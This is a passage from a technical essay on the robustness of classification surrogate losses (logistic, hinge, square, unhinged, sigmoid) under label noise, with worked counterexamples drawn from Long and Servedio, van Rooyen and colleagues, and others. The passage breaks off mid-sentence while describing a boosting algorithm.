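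This second loss slopes down at zero, as it should, with ℓ′(0) = −1/2. It fails calibration because it rises and falls again at scores far from zero. If scores are restricted to between −1.57 and 1.57, the infimum over zero and negative margins is 0.5 instead of 0, and the loss is calibrated. Calibration therefore depends on the permitted scores as well as the formula.

### How much error a noisy risk allows

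For symmetric losses that pass, the general theorem takes a simple form. Predicting the less probable label at some x adds |2η − 1| to the error and at least |2η − 1| × D to the conditional risk. Dividing one by the other gives Charoenphakdee and colleagues' bound,

excess error ≤ excess risk / D.

With the sigmoid loss, D is 0.5, so an excess risk of 0.01 allows an excess error of at most 2 percentage points. This limit falls in proportion to the excess risk, while with the exponential loss it falls only with the square root of the excess risk.

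A learner with noisy labels can estimate only the noisy risk. The symmetry formula shows that noise multiplies every difference in risk by 1 − 2ρ, so the clean excess risk is the noisy one divided by 1 − 2ρ. Hence

excess error on clean labels ≤ noisy excess risk / [(1 − 2ρ)D].

The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ) is 1.25 at a noise rate of 0.1, 1.67 at 0.2, 5 at 0.4 and 50 at 0.49. For the sigmoid loss, a noisy excess risk of 0.01 allows up to 3.3 points of excess error at ρ = 0.2 and 10 points at ρ = 0.4. The noise doesn't change the best classifier, but the learner has to minimize the noisy risk more precisely to guarantee the same accuracy. Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so making up for a factor of 5 takes about 25 times as much data.

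These results apply to the unhinged loss only under one more condition. Its conditional risk is 1 − (2η − 1)v, which decreases without limit as the score v grows in the direction of the sign of 2η − 1. The lowest risk over all functions is therefore minus infinity, so every function has infinite excess risk and the bound doesn't limit the error.

Suppose an email filter gives a score of 1000 to messages with x = 2 and −1 to all the others. Its unhinged risk is −249, far below the 0.3 of a filter that gives the correct sign everywhere with scores of size 1. Yet its error is 20%, higher than the second filter's Bayes error of 15%. Its risk is lower because the average loss at x = 2 is negative enough to outweigh the mistake at x = 1.

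Van Rooyen and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting scores to between −B and B. The best function then gives B wherever +1 is the more probable label and −B wherever −1 is. Changing B changes the size of the scores but not the predictions. If B is at least 1, the excess error is at most the clean excess risk, and therefore at most the noisy excess risk divided by 1 − 2ρ.

### Every calibrated loss is robust over all functions

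So far calibration has served to weed out bad symmetric losses. If the model class contains every function, calibration alone is also enough for robustness, and van Rooyen and colleagues' proof is short. It needs only the formula for the noisy class probability, (1 − 2ρ)η(x) + ρ. Subtracting 1/2 gives

noisy class probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − 1/2).

For ρ below 1/2 the multiplier is positive, so the more probable label at each x stays the same. By definition, the minimiser of a calibrated loss predicts the more probable label under whatever distribution the learner sees. Trained on clean labels, it predicts as the Bayes classifier does. Trained on noisy labels, it predicts as the Bayes classifier for the noisy distribution does, which is the same rule. Both errors on clean labels equal the Bayes error, so the loss is robust. (Where η is exactly 1/2, the two minimisers may disagree,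 but either prediction is wrong half the time.)

This robustness comes with accuracy, because the two errors are equal as a result of both being the lowest possible. The loss (1 − sin z)/2 also makes the two errors equal, but they can be as high as 85%.

The logistic loss qualifies. Its best score is ln(η/(1 − η)), which on clean labels is −1.39 for the emails with x = −1 and 0.41 for those with x = 1. With ρ = 0.2, these scores become −0.75 and 0.24. For x = −2 and x = 2, where the clean labels are certain, the best scores are −∞ and ∞ on clean labels and −1.39 and 1.39 on noisy ones. In all four cases, the clean and noisy scores have the same sign. Noise also removes the technical difficulty of infinite scores, because it keeps every class probability strictly between 0 and 1.

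The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ) doesn't favour symmetric losses either. A classifier's excess error on noisy labels is 1 − 2ρ times its excess error on clean ones, whatever loss produced it. Applying Bartlett and colleagues' theorem to the noisy distribution therefore gives, for every calibrated loss,

ψ((1 − 2ρ) × clean excess error) ≤ noisy excess risk.

Losses differ in the shape of ψ. Suppose the clean labels are fully predictable and 40% of them have flipped. Each misclassified example adds at least 0.1 to the noisy excess risk under the sigmoid loss, but may add as little as 0.020 under the exponential loss. A noisy excess risk of 0.001 therefore allows an error of up to 1% with the sigmoid and 5% with the exponential.

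That looks like an advantage for the symmetric loss, but its size is hard to judge because the two risks have different scales and may not fall equally fast as data accumulate. Bartlett and colleagues show that strictly convex losses can converge unusually quickly when few class probabilities are near 1/2. Symmetric label noise pushes all of them towards 1/2, so it probably reduces this benefit too.

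### What happens to the probabilities

Many uses of a classifier require the probability η(x) as well as the predicted label. For example, a spam filter might delete a message only if it is at least 90% likely to be spam and move less certain cases to a folder.

A calibrated symmetric loss cannot provide an estimate of the class probability η(x). Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the best score is M when η(x) is above 1/2 and −M when it is below, where M is a margin at which the loss is lowest. (If the loss only approaches its infimum, as the sigmoid does, the best scores are infinite.) A message that is 51% likely to be spam therefore gets the same score as one that is certain to be spam. They note that this makes symmetric losses unsuitable for classifiers that should abstain when they are unsure.

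A strictly proper loss is one for which the true class probability is the unique best estimate. The logistic loss is strictly proper once 1/(1 + e^(−v)) converts each score v into a probability. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) generalises calibration from the threshold 1/2 to any threshold c between 0 and 1, so that the best estimate must fall on the same side of c as the true probability. A loss is strictly proper if and only if it is calibrated at every threshold. Ordinary calibration covers only c = 1/2, which is enough for choosing labels but not for estimating probabilities.

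Label noise moves every threshold except that one. The table shows what an unrestricted learner would get for the emails.

| | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of spam | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Logistic loss, clean labels: probability | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Logistic loss, ρ = 0.2: probability | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| Unhinged loss, clean or noisy labels: score | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

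When trained on clean labels with the logistic loss, the filter correctly deletes only the messages with x = 2. After training on noisy labels, it deletes nothing because its highest estimate is 0.8. The unhinged loss gives x = 1 and x = 2 the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

The distortion is the less serious of the two failures because it can be undone if ρ is known. Subtracting ρ from each estimate and dividing by 1 − 2ρ turns 0.56 back into 0.6 and 0.8 back into 1. No such correction can recover a probability from a score that shows only whether the probability is above or below 1/2.

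Van Rooyen and colleagues suggest a way round this with the unhinged loss: train many classifiers with different weights on the two labels. If the weights are 1 − c for positive labels and c for negative ones, the best score is positive exactly where the class probability exceeds c, so a series of classifiers with different values of c brackets the probability. But the weighted loss is no longer symmetric unless c is 1/2, and on noisy data the series brackets the noisy probability rather than the clean one.

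Reid and Williamson state that all convex proper losses are non-robust to misclassification noise, yet the logistic loss was robust in the test above. The disagreement seems to come from different definitions of robustness. Noise changes the minimiser of a strictly proper loss, from 0.6 to 0.56 at x = 1, so the loss is not robust under a definition that requires the same minimiser. The definition used here requires only the same error, which this shift does not change.

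### The argument against preferring robust losses

Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, turn these observations into a general objection. They ask what an ideal, fully flexible model would learn from noisy labels with either kind of loss. Their noise model allows the flip rate to vary with x, provided that the true label stays more likely than any particular wrong one and that all wrong labels are equally likely. For K classes and a flip rate ω(x), the noisy probability of each class is

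(1 − ω(x)K/(K − 1)) × true probability + ω(x)/(K − 1).

Because the multiplier is positive, the most probable class stays the same at every x, and a strictly proper loss such as cross-entropy still leads to the most accurate classifier. One of their illustrations uses two classes arranged in circles. A small network trained with 20% of labels flipped classified 98.4% of clean test examples correctly, compared with 99.2% after training on clean labels, but its probabilities became visibly less certain.

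They also examine whether the probabilities are reliable, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. (Such probabilities are usually called "calibrated" too, but this property is different from classification calibration.) Neither kind of loss ensures this under noise. After noisy training with the logistic loss, the filter gives messages with x = 2 an 80% probability of being spam when all of them are. The mean absolute error makes the filter overconfident instead. Its best estimates are always 0 or 1, so the filter gives every message with x = 1 or x = 2 a 100% probability, although only 80% of these messages are spam. Unlike the distortion in the logistic loss, this overconfidence also occurs with clean labels.

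Olmin and Lindsten conclude that there is "no theoretical motivation" for preferring an arbitrary robust loss to a strictly proper one, since both preserve accuracy and neither gives reliable probabilities. This seems right for the ideal model they describe. They set aside corrections that use the noise rate because people seldom know it, so if anything their conclusion understates the case for proper losses.

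The argument still holds up well when data are finite. Suppose the filter learns a separate score for each of the four values of x from a random sample. The sample is itself a distribution, so every calibrated loss, symmetric or not, makes the filter predict the majority label among the sampled messages at each x. With 101 messages at x = 1, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time on clean labels and about 11% of the time when ρ = 0.2, whichever calibrated loss the filter uses.

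If every message is unique, each x has only one label, and that label is the majority. The minimiser of any calibrated loss then reproduces all the training labels, including the wrong ones. Van Rooyen and colleagues' guarantee for finite samples does not help here, because it bounds sampling error by a term that measures how well the model class can fit random labels. For the class of all functions with bounded scores, that term does not shrink as the sample grows.

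Olmin and Lindsten tested this on the MNIST digits, using networks with one hidden layer of 500 units and flipping up to half of the training labels. With cross-entropy, the networks fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, within 500 epochs (passes through the data), and accuracy on clean test images fell as they did so. With the mean absolute error and random starting weights, test accuracy stayed high, which looks like the robustness that the theory predicts.

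They then trained with the mean absolute error again, but started from the weights that cross-entropy had produced. These networks behaved much more like those trained with cross-entropy and overfitted the noisy labels. They also reached a lower training loss than the networks with random starting weights, so those earlier networks had not found the minimum of their loss. Their good test results came from stopping short of it. The theorem about symmetric losses concerns exact minimisers, so it can't explain those results. The benefit of the mean absolute error therefore depended on the training process. The loss can still be a good choice, since a network that stops short of the minimum may classify well.

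The objection is weaker for limited models. It assumes that the model can represent the noisy class probabilities, which can be hard even when the clean problem is easy. Suppose a linear rule separates the two classes perfectly and 40% of labels flip. The ideal logistic score is then 0.41 for every positive example and −0.41 for every negative one. A linear score grows with distance from the dividing line, so on most data sets it cannot take just two values, and the learner can only approximate the ideal scores. Van Rooyen and colleagues conjecture that for this reason strictly proper losses whose scores can range over all real numbers are never robust with linear models.

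A symmetric loss avoids this difficulty because it cancels the noise without requiring the model class to contain any particular function. This is a theoretical reason to prefer a symmetric loss when the model class is limited and the labels are noisy, provided that the loss would have led to a good classifier on clean labels. Calibration cannot guarantee that it would have, because calibration assumes that the learner can set the score at each x separately.

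## Small data sets where robustness and accuracy come apart

A linear rule has only one weight for each feature, so a change that raises the score of one example may lower the score of another. Long and Servedio used this in a 2010 paper to build a set of four examples on which the logistic loss is accurate until labels start to flip. Their later note on the unhinged loss contains a similar set on which that loss misclassifies half of the data, with or without noise. Both sets have two features, so every score is easy to work out by hand.

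### Accurate until labels flip

The examples in Long and Servedio (2010) all have the label +1. Their positions depend on a small positive number γ. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no constant term.

| Example | Position | Copies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ |
| Puller | (γ, 5γ) | 1 | γw₁ + 5γw₂ |
| Penalizer | (γ, −γ) | 2 | γw₁ − γw₂ |

Any rule with w₁ > 0 and w₂ = 0 classifies all four examples correctly. At γ = 0.05, such a rule gives the large-margin example a score 20 times that of each other example. This imbalance does no harm on clean labels, because the learner can raise w₁ until all the scores are high and the logistic risk is close to zero.

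Now suppose a third of the labels flip. An example with score s has an average logistic loss of (2/3)ℓ(s) + (1/3)ℓ(−s), which is lowest at s = ln 2 = 0.69. Above that score, raising s increases the loss from the flipped labels by more than it reduces the loss from the true labels. With w₂ = 0, the puller and the penalizers would reach a score of 0.69 only at w₁ = 13.9, where the average loss on the large-margin example would be 4.6. The large-margin example therefore keeps w₁ down to about 0.8, which gives the other three examples scores of 0.04.

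The only other way to raise those scores is to change w₂. Each unit of w₂ adds 5γ to the puller's score and subtracts γ from each penalizer's, so the total rises by 3γ. *Smoothly Giving up* (Sypherd, Stromberg and colleagues, 2023) searched a grid of weights for the minimiser at γ = 0.05 and found w = (0.79, 1.41). The table compares this minimiser with the best rule that uses only the first feature.

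| Example | Score, w = (0.80, 0) | Noisy loss | Score, w = (0.79, 1.41) | Noisy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 0.80 | 0.638 | 0.79 | 0.638 |
| Puller | 0.04 | 0.687 | 0.39 | 0.647 |
| Penalizer (each) | 0.04 | 0.687 | −0.03 | 0.698 |
| Average of all four | | 0.674 | | 0.670 |

The minimiser gives both penalizers negative scores, so its error is 50%. The gap in risk is small, but no rule that classifies all four examples correctly has a noisy risk below 0.671.

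### Why the same thing happens to every convex potential

The argument needs only the slope of the noisy loss,

g(s) = (1 − ρ)ℓ′(s) − ρℓ′(−s).

For a convex potential, the slope at zero, g(0) = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ′(0), is negative. The slope never decreases as s grows, and it is positive at high scores, where the loss on true labels has levelled off but the loss on flipped labels is still rising.

At the minimum, the risk must be flat in both directions. For w₂ this means that

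5 × g(puller's score) = 2 × g(penalizer's score).

For w₁, this means that g(w₁) must balance two terms proportional to γ. If γ is tiny, w₁ stays moderate, so γw₁ adds almost nothing to the scores of the puller and the penalizers. Let u = γw₂, which makes those scores about 5u and −u. At u = 0, the two sides of the equation are 5g(0) and 2g(0), and the left side is lower because g(0) is negative. A positive u raises the left side and lowers the right, while a negative u does the reverse. The two sides can therefore be equal only at a positive u, where the penalizers have negative scores.

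This works for any convex potential and any noise rate between 0 and 1/2, provided that γ is small enough. In their own proof, Long and Servedio find, for each loss and noise rate, a specific γ below 1/6 at which w₂ = (1 + γ)w₁ is a minimiser. The penalizers then score −γ²w₁, which is slightly negative, so they are misclassified.

How small γ must be depends on the noise rate. The logistic loss fails when γ is below 0.080 if a third of the labels flip, below 0.057 at 10% noise, and below 0.0085 at 1%. With γ = 0.05, it therefore gets all four examples right at 1% noise but half of them wrong at 10%. Readers of some summaries of the theorem, including the one that opens van Rooyen and colleagues' preprint, could wrongly conclude that a single data set makes every convex potential fail at every noise rate.

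In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) show that the failure also occurs with losses that treat the two labels differently, and that noise can even push their error above 50%. Richer models avoid the problem.

Another option is to use a non-convex loss. Sypherd and colleagues study a family of losses with a parameter α that runs from the exponential loss (α = 1/2) through the logistic (α = 1) to the sigmoid (α = ∞). Above α = 1 the losses level off at very negative margins, which limits the loss from a flipped label on the large-margin example. Sypherd and colleagues prove that accurate solutions to the 2010 problem then exist. But not every non-convex loss helps. Van Rooyen and colleagues minimised two others, from TangentBoost and t-logistic regression, with γ = 1/60 and 30% noise, and both minimisers misclassified the penalizers.

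### Early stopping and limits on the weights

Long and Servedio were mainly interested in boosting, a method that builds a linear score from weak rules, each only somewhat better than chance. The two features stand for the outputs of two weak rules. In each round, the algorithm adjusts the one weight whose change would lower the risk fastest. A common defence against noisy labels is to stop after a few rounds, before the algorithm fits them.

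To show that stopping early does not help, Long and Servedio rotate the four examples around the origin until the bad minimiser lies on one of the axes. Rotating the weights along with the examples leaves every score unchanged. The steepest first step then runs along that axis and ends exactly at the minimiser, so stopping after one round gives the same classifier as continuing.

A second defence limits the size of the weights by requiring |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ C. The proof uses two positive examples, one at (2γ, −γ) with weight 1 + ε and one at (−γ, 2γ) with weight 1, where ε is a small positive number. Equal positive weights w₁ = w₂ classify both correctly. But if C is fixed and γ is small enough, every permitted score is close to zero, where a smooth loss is almost a straight line, so only the weighted total of the scores matters. One unit of w₁ adds (1 + 2ε)γ to this total, and one unit of w₂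 adds only (1 − ε)γ. The learner therefore sets w₁ = C and w₂ = 0, which gives the example at (−γ, 2γ) a score of −γC and misclassifies it, for an error just under 50%.

This calculation also holds with no flipped labels, so the limit on the weights is enough to cause the failure. The result still shows that such a limit doesn't prevent convex potentials from failing, but it is not an example of noise making a good classifier bad. Long and Servedio explain the cause in the same 2010 paper. When the loss is effectively linear in the margin, increasing the margin of a correctly classified example can lower the loss as much as correcting a misclassified one. In 2015, van Rooyen and colleagues proposed a loss that is linear everywhere.

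### The unhinged loss averages the data

The unhinged risk is the average of 1 − y(w·x). Since w is the same for all examples, this equals

1 − w·v, where v = average of y·x.

If w has length at most r, the risk is lowest when w has length r and points in the same direction as v. Training therefore only requires calculating v, which is the mean position of the positive examples times their share of the data, minus the same product for the negatives. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that this is a nearest-centroid classifier, a much older method that compares an example with the centre of each class. Label noise multiplies v by 1 − 2ρ and leaves its direction unchanged.

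On the 2010 examples, v = ((1 + 3γ)/4, 3γ/4). A rule with these weights gives each penalizer a score of γ/4, which is positive for every γ, and the other two examples score higher. The rule learned with the unhinged loss therefore makes no mistakes on this data at any noise rate below 1/2.

Van Rooyen and colleagues tested this on random samples. In each of 125 trials, they trained on 800 examples with flipped labels and measured the error on 1,000 test examples. They used linear scores with no constant term and almost no regularisation. The table gives the mean error, with the standard deviation across trials in brackets.

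| Noise rate | Hinge | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| 10% | 15% (27) | 0% (0) |
| 20% | 21% (30) | 0% (0) |
| 30% | 38% (37) | 0% (0) |
| 40% | 42% (36) | 0% (0) |
| 49% | 47% (38) | 34% (48) |

The 34% in the last row reflects the small sample. The standard deviation of 48 points is about what we would expect if every prediction were wrong in a third of the trials and right in the rest. At 49% noise, the roughly 200 copies of the large-margin example have on average only four more true labels than flipped ones, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the average often has the wrong sign.

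The paper gives γ = 1/2 for this experiment, which must be a mistake. The hinge loss can fail on these examples only if γ is at most 1/6. At γ = 1/2 its minimiser classifies all of them correctly at every noise rate below 1/2, which contradicts the middle column. The general pattern agrees with the theory, but the exact percentages are hard to interpret without the true γ.

### Wrong on clean labels

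The unhinged loss is not always the better choice for linear rules, although the 2010 data might suggest it is. *The perils of being unhinged*, which Long and Servedio published in *Neural Computation* in 2022, gives a counterexample. A quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter is at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half is at (γ, −2γ), and all labels are again positive. The first feature is always positive, so w = (1, 0) again classifies every point correctly.

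The average of y·x is

v = (1/4 + 3γ/4, √(1 − γ²)/4 − γ).

At γ = 0.05 this is (0.2875, 0.1997). The example at (0.05, −0.1) has a score of 0.05 × 0.2875 − 0.1 × 0.1997 = −0.0056, which is on the wrong side of zero. Half of the data is at that point, so the error is 50% even with no flipped labels. The same happens for every positive γ below about 0.09.

The table compares the perfect rule with the minimiser when both have length 1.

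| Example | Share | Score, w = (1, 0) | Score, w = (0.82, 0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| (0.05, 0.999) | 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| (0.05, −0.1) | 1/2 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Average score | | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Unhinged risk | | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The minimiser has a lower risk because it raises the score of the second example from 0.05 to 0.61. That example was already classified correctly, so the larger margin doesn't improve accuracy. But it lowers the risk by more than the drop in the other two scores raises it, even though one of those scores changes sign.

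Noise changes none of this, so the unhinged loss is robust here but has an error of 50%. Apart from the trivial exceptions, it is the only convex loss with strong robustness, so no convex loss can combine strong robustness with a guarantee of accuracy for linear rules, even on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly.

### One slope causes both results

The unhinged loss falls by 1 for each extra unit of margin, whether or not the example is classified correctly. The logistic loss falls by 0.73 per unit at a margin of −1, by 0.27 at a margin of 1 and by 0.007 at a margin of 5. This shrinking slope helps accuracy on clean labels. There is little to gain from increasing the margin of an example that is already safely on the right side, and the remaining mistakes determine how the weights change next.

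This decline in slope is a weakness when labels are noisy. At a margin of 5, each true label pushes the score up with a force of 0.007, while each flipped label pushes it down with a force of 0.993, so even 1% noise is enough for the flipped labels to outweigh the true ones. Under the unhinged loss both forces are 1 at every margin, so noise at rate ρ only reduces the net push to 1 − 2ρ. The constant slope makes the loss robust, but it also means that increasing an already adequate margin lowers the loss as much as an equal increase that corrects a mistake.

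Long and Servedio note that gradient descent on the unhinged loss moves in the direction of v at every step, because the loss has a constant slope and so its gradient doesn't depend on the current weights w. If training starts at zero, w is always a multiple of v, so the classifier doesn't change after the first step. From any other starting point, the angle between w and v shrinks towards zero.

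Boosting is based on coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time. With the unhinged loss, coordinate descent always chooses the weight with the largest entry in v. Since v never changes, it chooses the same weight in every round, and a boosting algorithm could keep adding the same weak rule forever. Unless there is a tie, the final rule uses a single feature. AdaBoost avoids this because the exponential loss emphasizes the examples that the current rule gets wrong, so the next weak rule can correct them.

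This defect happens to help on the 2022 examples. The largest entry in v is the first, 0.2875, and the first feature alone classifies every example correctly. So coordinate descent succeeds where gradient descent fails, but only because of how the axes are oriented. On the pair at (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ), coordinate descent also picks the first feature, gets the second example wrong and never corrects it.

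### The square loss fails on different data

The appendix to van Rooyen and colleagues' 2015 preprint gives an example of poor classification for each of the two convex losses that are robust with linear scores. They did not claim that the unhinged loss is always accurate.

The example for the square loss is the 2010 data without noise. The printed formula for the second weight contains an error, as do the scores that follow from it. Solving the equations again gives

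w₁ = (3 + 8γ)/(3 + 8γ²), w₂ = (1 − γ)/(3γ(3 + 8γ²)),

and each penalizer has the score

(12γ − 1)(2γ + 1)/(9 + 24γ²).

This is negative exactly when γ is below 1/12, the threshold van Rooyen and colleagues state. At γ = 0.05, the weights are (1.13, 2.10) and the scores are 1.13 for the large-margin example, 0.58 for the puller and −0.05 for the penalizers. The error is 50% on clean labels and, because the square loss is robust, also 50% on noisy ones.

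Their simulation gives a different figure, 25%, for the square loss on clean labels. No value of γ gives 25%, because the square loss misclassifies either both penalizers or no points at all. The simulated data probably differed from the published description in more than the value of γ.

The square loss fails here for a similar reason to the logistic loss under noise. It is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond that, so the large-margin example keeps w₁ close to 1 even when every label is correct. The learner then uses w₂ to raise the puller's score, which lowers the penalizers' scores. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z)², removes the penalty for margins above 1. With w = (1/γ, 0), every margin is at least 1 and the loss is zero, so minimizing it classifies the clean data perfectly. But the squared hinge is a convex potential, so label noise can still make it fail.

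### A failure with both labels

The appendix's example for the unhinged loss has three equally likely points, with (1, 2) and (1, −4) labelled positive and (−1, 1) labelled negative. Multiplying each position by its label gives (1, 2), (1, −4) and (1, −1), whose average is v = (1, −1).

| Example | Label | Margin, w = (1, −1) | Margin, w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −4) | +1 | 5 | 1 |
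| (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The unhinged loss misclassifies the first point because (1, −4) is further from the origin and dominates the average. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe the result as no better than random guessing, but one mistake in three is an error of 33%. Minimizing the square loss gives w = (1, 0), which has zero loss because every example has a margin of exactly 1. Both losses are robust, but only the square loss is accurate here and only the unhinged loss is accurate on the 2010 data with γ below 1/12, so neither is better in general.

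These examples are consistent with the proof that the unhinged loss is classification-calibrated, because calibration assumes a limit on the scores and the examples limit only the length of w. Among all functions with scores between −B and B, the best one gives B to every positive example and −B to every negative one. On the appendix's three points, the linear rule w = (B, 0) does this. Among rules of length 1, however, the learner can choose one that gives (1, −4) a score of 3.5, which more than makes up for a score of −0.7 at (1, 2).

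Van Rooyen and colleagues suggest requiring every training example's score to lie between −1 and 1. On their three points this produces the perfect rule w = (1, 0), but it doesn't solve the problem on the 2022 data. At γ = 0.05 the best weights under this restriction are (1, 0.95), and the example at (0.05, −0.1) still has a negative score, −0.045. The best function would give all the 2022 examples a score of 1, and no linear rule can do that.

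### Two objections

It is fair to describe the 2010 result as a change from 0% error to 50%, even though the logistic loss has no minimiser on clean, separable data. The logistic risk on that data can approach zero only if every margin becomes large, so the classifier must eventually be right about every example. With noise, every convex potential has a minimiser for any data with finite variance, as Long and Servedio prove in an appendix to the 2022 note. Whatever the weights, at least a share ρ of the labels at each point disagree with the sign of the score, and scaling the weights up makes the loss on those labels grow without limit.

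The unhinged loss has a minimiser only if the length of w is limited. But gradient descent without a limit also ends up with w pointing in the direction of v, so the limit doesn't explain the 50% error on the 2022 data.

The other, more obvious objection is that all the examples in both of Long and Servedio's sets are positive, so a rule with a constant term could label everything positive and make no errors. Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the 2010 result requires a score without a constant term.

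A small change to the data removes this escape. Take half of the weight at each point x, move it to −x and change its label to −1. A linear score without a constant term gives the moved half the same margin as before, because the score and the label both change sign. With a constant term b, an example that had margin m now has margin m + b for the half that stayed and m − b for the half that moved. For any convex loss,

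½ℓ(m + b) + ½ℓ(m − b) ≥ ℓ(m),

so a constant term can never reduce the risk. The same holds for the noisy loss, which is also convex. The old minimisers therefore remain minimisers, with b = 0, and they still get half of the data wrong. The two classes are now equally common, and w = (1, 0) still separates them perfectly.

For the unhinged loss the two sides are equal, so b has no effect on the risk. If the length limit covers b as well as w, the minimizer must have b = 0, because a nonzero b would leave less length for w without lowering the risk. A user could still adjust the threshold after training. On the reflected 2022 data this lowers the error from 50% to 25% at best, because any threshold that corrects the positive examples near zero leaves their negative mirror images wrong. On the appendix's three points, however, a threshold of −1.5 separates the classes perfectly, because the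 positive examples have scores of −1 and 5 and the negative one has a score of −2.

Long and Servedio's 2010 experiments already used data with this symmetry. Each of their 100 data sets had 4,000 examples with 21 features, each +1 or −1, and both labels were equally likely. A majority vote of the features gives the true label of every example. After 100 rounds of boosting with 10% noise, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. LogitBoost uses the logistic loss, and MadaBoost uses a loss that is linear for negative margins and exponential for positive ones. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) also tested a version with equally common labels and found that 10% noise severely degraded both AdaBoost and LogitBoost. The failure of convex potentials therefore doesn't depend on having only one label, or on features as unequal in size as those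 in the four-example set.

### How each loss does on each data set

The table shows the error on clean labels for linear scores without a constant term, with γ = 0.05 and, for training on noisy labels, a noise rate of one third. We include the sigmoid loss because it is symmetric but not convex. With no limit on the weights, scaling up a perfect rule brings its sigmoid risk as close to zero as we like, so minimizing the risk on separable data also minimizes the error. The sigmoid row assumes that training finds the lowest risk, which is not guaranteed for a non-convex loss. For the sigmoid loss, and for the logistic loss on clean labels, the figures are limits as the weights grow.

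| Loss | 2010 data, clean | 2010 data, noisy | 2022 data, clean | 2022 data, noisy | 2015 appendix, clean | 2015 appendix, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Hinge | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Square | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Unhinged | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Sigmoid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the 2022 data, all four convex losses misclassify half the examples when a third of the labels are flipped, so these results give no reason to return to the logistic loss when many labels are wrong. At 10% noise, though, the logistic loss still classifies every example correctly, while the unhinged loss has an error of 50% at any noise rate, including zero.

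## How the choice of model changes the result

A calibrated loss leads to the Bayes classifier when the learner can choose any function. A learner restricted to linear rules may choose a different rule even when the Bayes classifier is linear, because the rule with the lowest surrogate risk may not have the lowest error. A richer model can fix this, but it usually requires more data or computation. For some losses, cleaner labels can also fix it.

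### When the best score is missing from the class

Calibration carries over to a restricted class if the class contains a function that minimises the surrogate risk over all functions. The minimum within the class is then the overall minimum, so every minimiser in the class predicts as the Bayes classifier does. It isn't enough for the class to contain the Bayes classifier. On Long and Servedio's 2010 data, with γ = 0.05, every linear rule with w₁ > 0 and w₂ = 0 is a Bayes classifier. But when a third of the labels flip, the ideal logistic score is 0.69 at every example, and no linear rule gives that score at all three positions. Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that the linear rule with the lowest logistic risk has the lowest error.

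Reid and Williamson point out that the choice between proper losses matters only when the learner is restricted in which functions it can choose. If it can choose any function, minimizing any strictly proper loss gives the true class probabilities. In their example of a restricted learner, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner estimates the probability of a positive label as h = αx, with α between 0 and 1. It predicts the positive label when h is at least 1/2, that is, when x is at least 1/(2α).

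The table compares two convex, strictly proper losses, giving the α that minimises each one and the resulting error. Loss A is h − 1 − ln h for a positive example and h for a negative one. Loss B is its mirror image, 1 − h for a positive example and −h − ln(1 − h) for a negative one.

| Class probability | Lowest error in the class | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 19.5% (α = 0.71) | 19.8% (α = 0.67) | 20.8% (α = 0.82) |
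| (1 + x)/3 | 41.7% (α = 1) | 41.7% (α = 1) | 42.3% (α = 0.78) |
| x³ | 15.5% (α = 0.63) | 25.0% (α = 0.50) | 15.7% (α = 0.66) |

Reid and Williamson used the first two rows to argue that neither loss is always better. Their minimisers are correct, but their printed errors use a decision threshold of x = α/2 instead of 1/(2α). With the correct threshold, loss A is better in both rows. Loss A is worse in the third row, which is not in their paper, so their conclusion still holds. Minimising loss A always sets α to twice the overall share of positives, capped at 1, wherever those positives lie. With class probability x³ that share is 1/4, so α is 0.5 and the learner predicts the negative label almost everywhere. The model class contains the Bayes classifier in all three rows.

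The loss of accuracy can be much larger. Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, consider linear rules and any convex, non-negative loss of the margin. They prove that for any direction θ there is a distribution on which θ gives the Bayes classifier, yet every minimiser of the surrogate risk is almost at right angles to θ and has a higher error. The distribution depends on the loss, so the theorem doesn't imply that all these losses fail on the same data.

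### Boosting trees on the 2010 data

The 2010 result looks paradoxical for a proper loss. Under symmetric noise, every example has a positive label with probability 1 − ρ, which is above 1/2. A learner that estimated this probability correctly would make no mistakes, and a proper loss is supposed to reward correct estimates. Mansour and colleagues investigated which part of the learner causes this result.

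The 2010 theorem covers losses that depend only on the margin and so treat the two labels alike. Mansour and colleagues began by extending it to proper losses that don't, provided they are differentiable and have a lower bound. For noise rates of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, they adjusted γ and the position of the puller until the linear minimiser got at least half of the clean examples wrong. Boosting with early stopping fails in the same way on a rotated copy of the data.

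With some of these losses, the model misclassifies three of the four examples. The error exceeds 50% because the threshold is wrong, not because the model is linear. When a loss treats positive and negative labels differently, a score of zero may correspond to an estimated probability other than 1/2. Suppose it corresponds to 0.75. With a third of the labels flipped, the correct estimate is 0.67, which corresponds to a negative score. Even an unrestricted learner that classified by the sign of the score would then label all four examples negative.

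Next they varied the model, using an algorithm called ModaBoost (for "model-adaptive boosting"). It builds a score in rounds:

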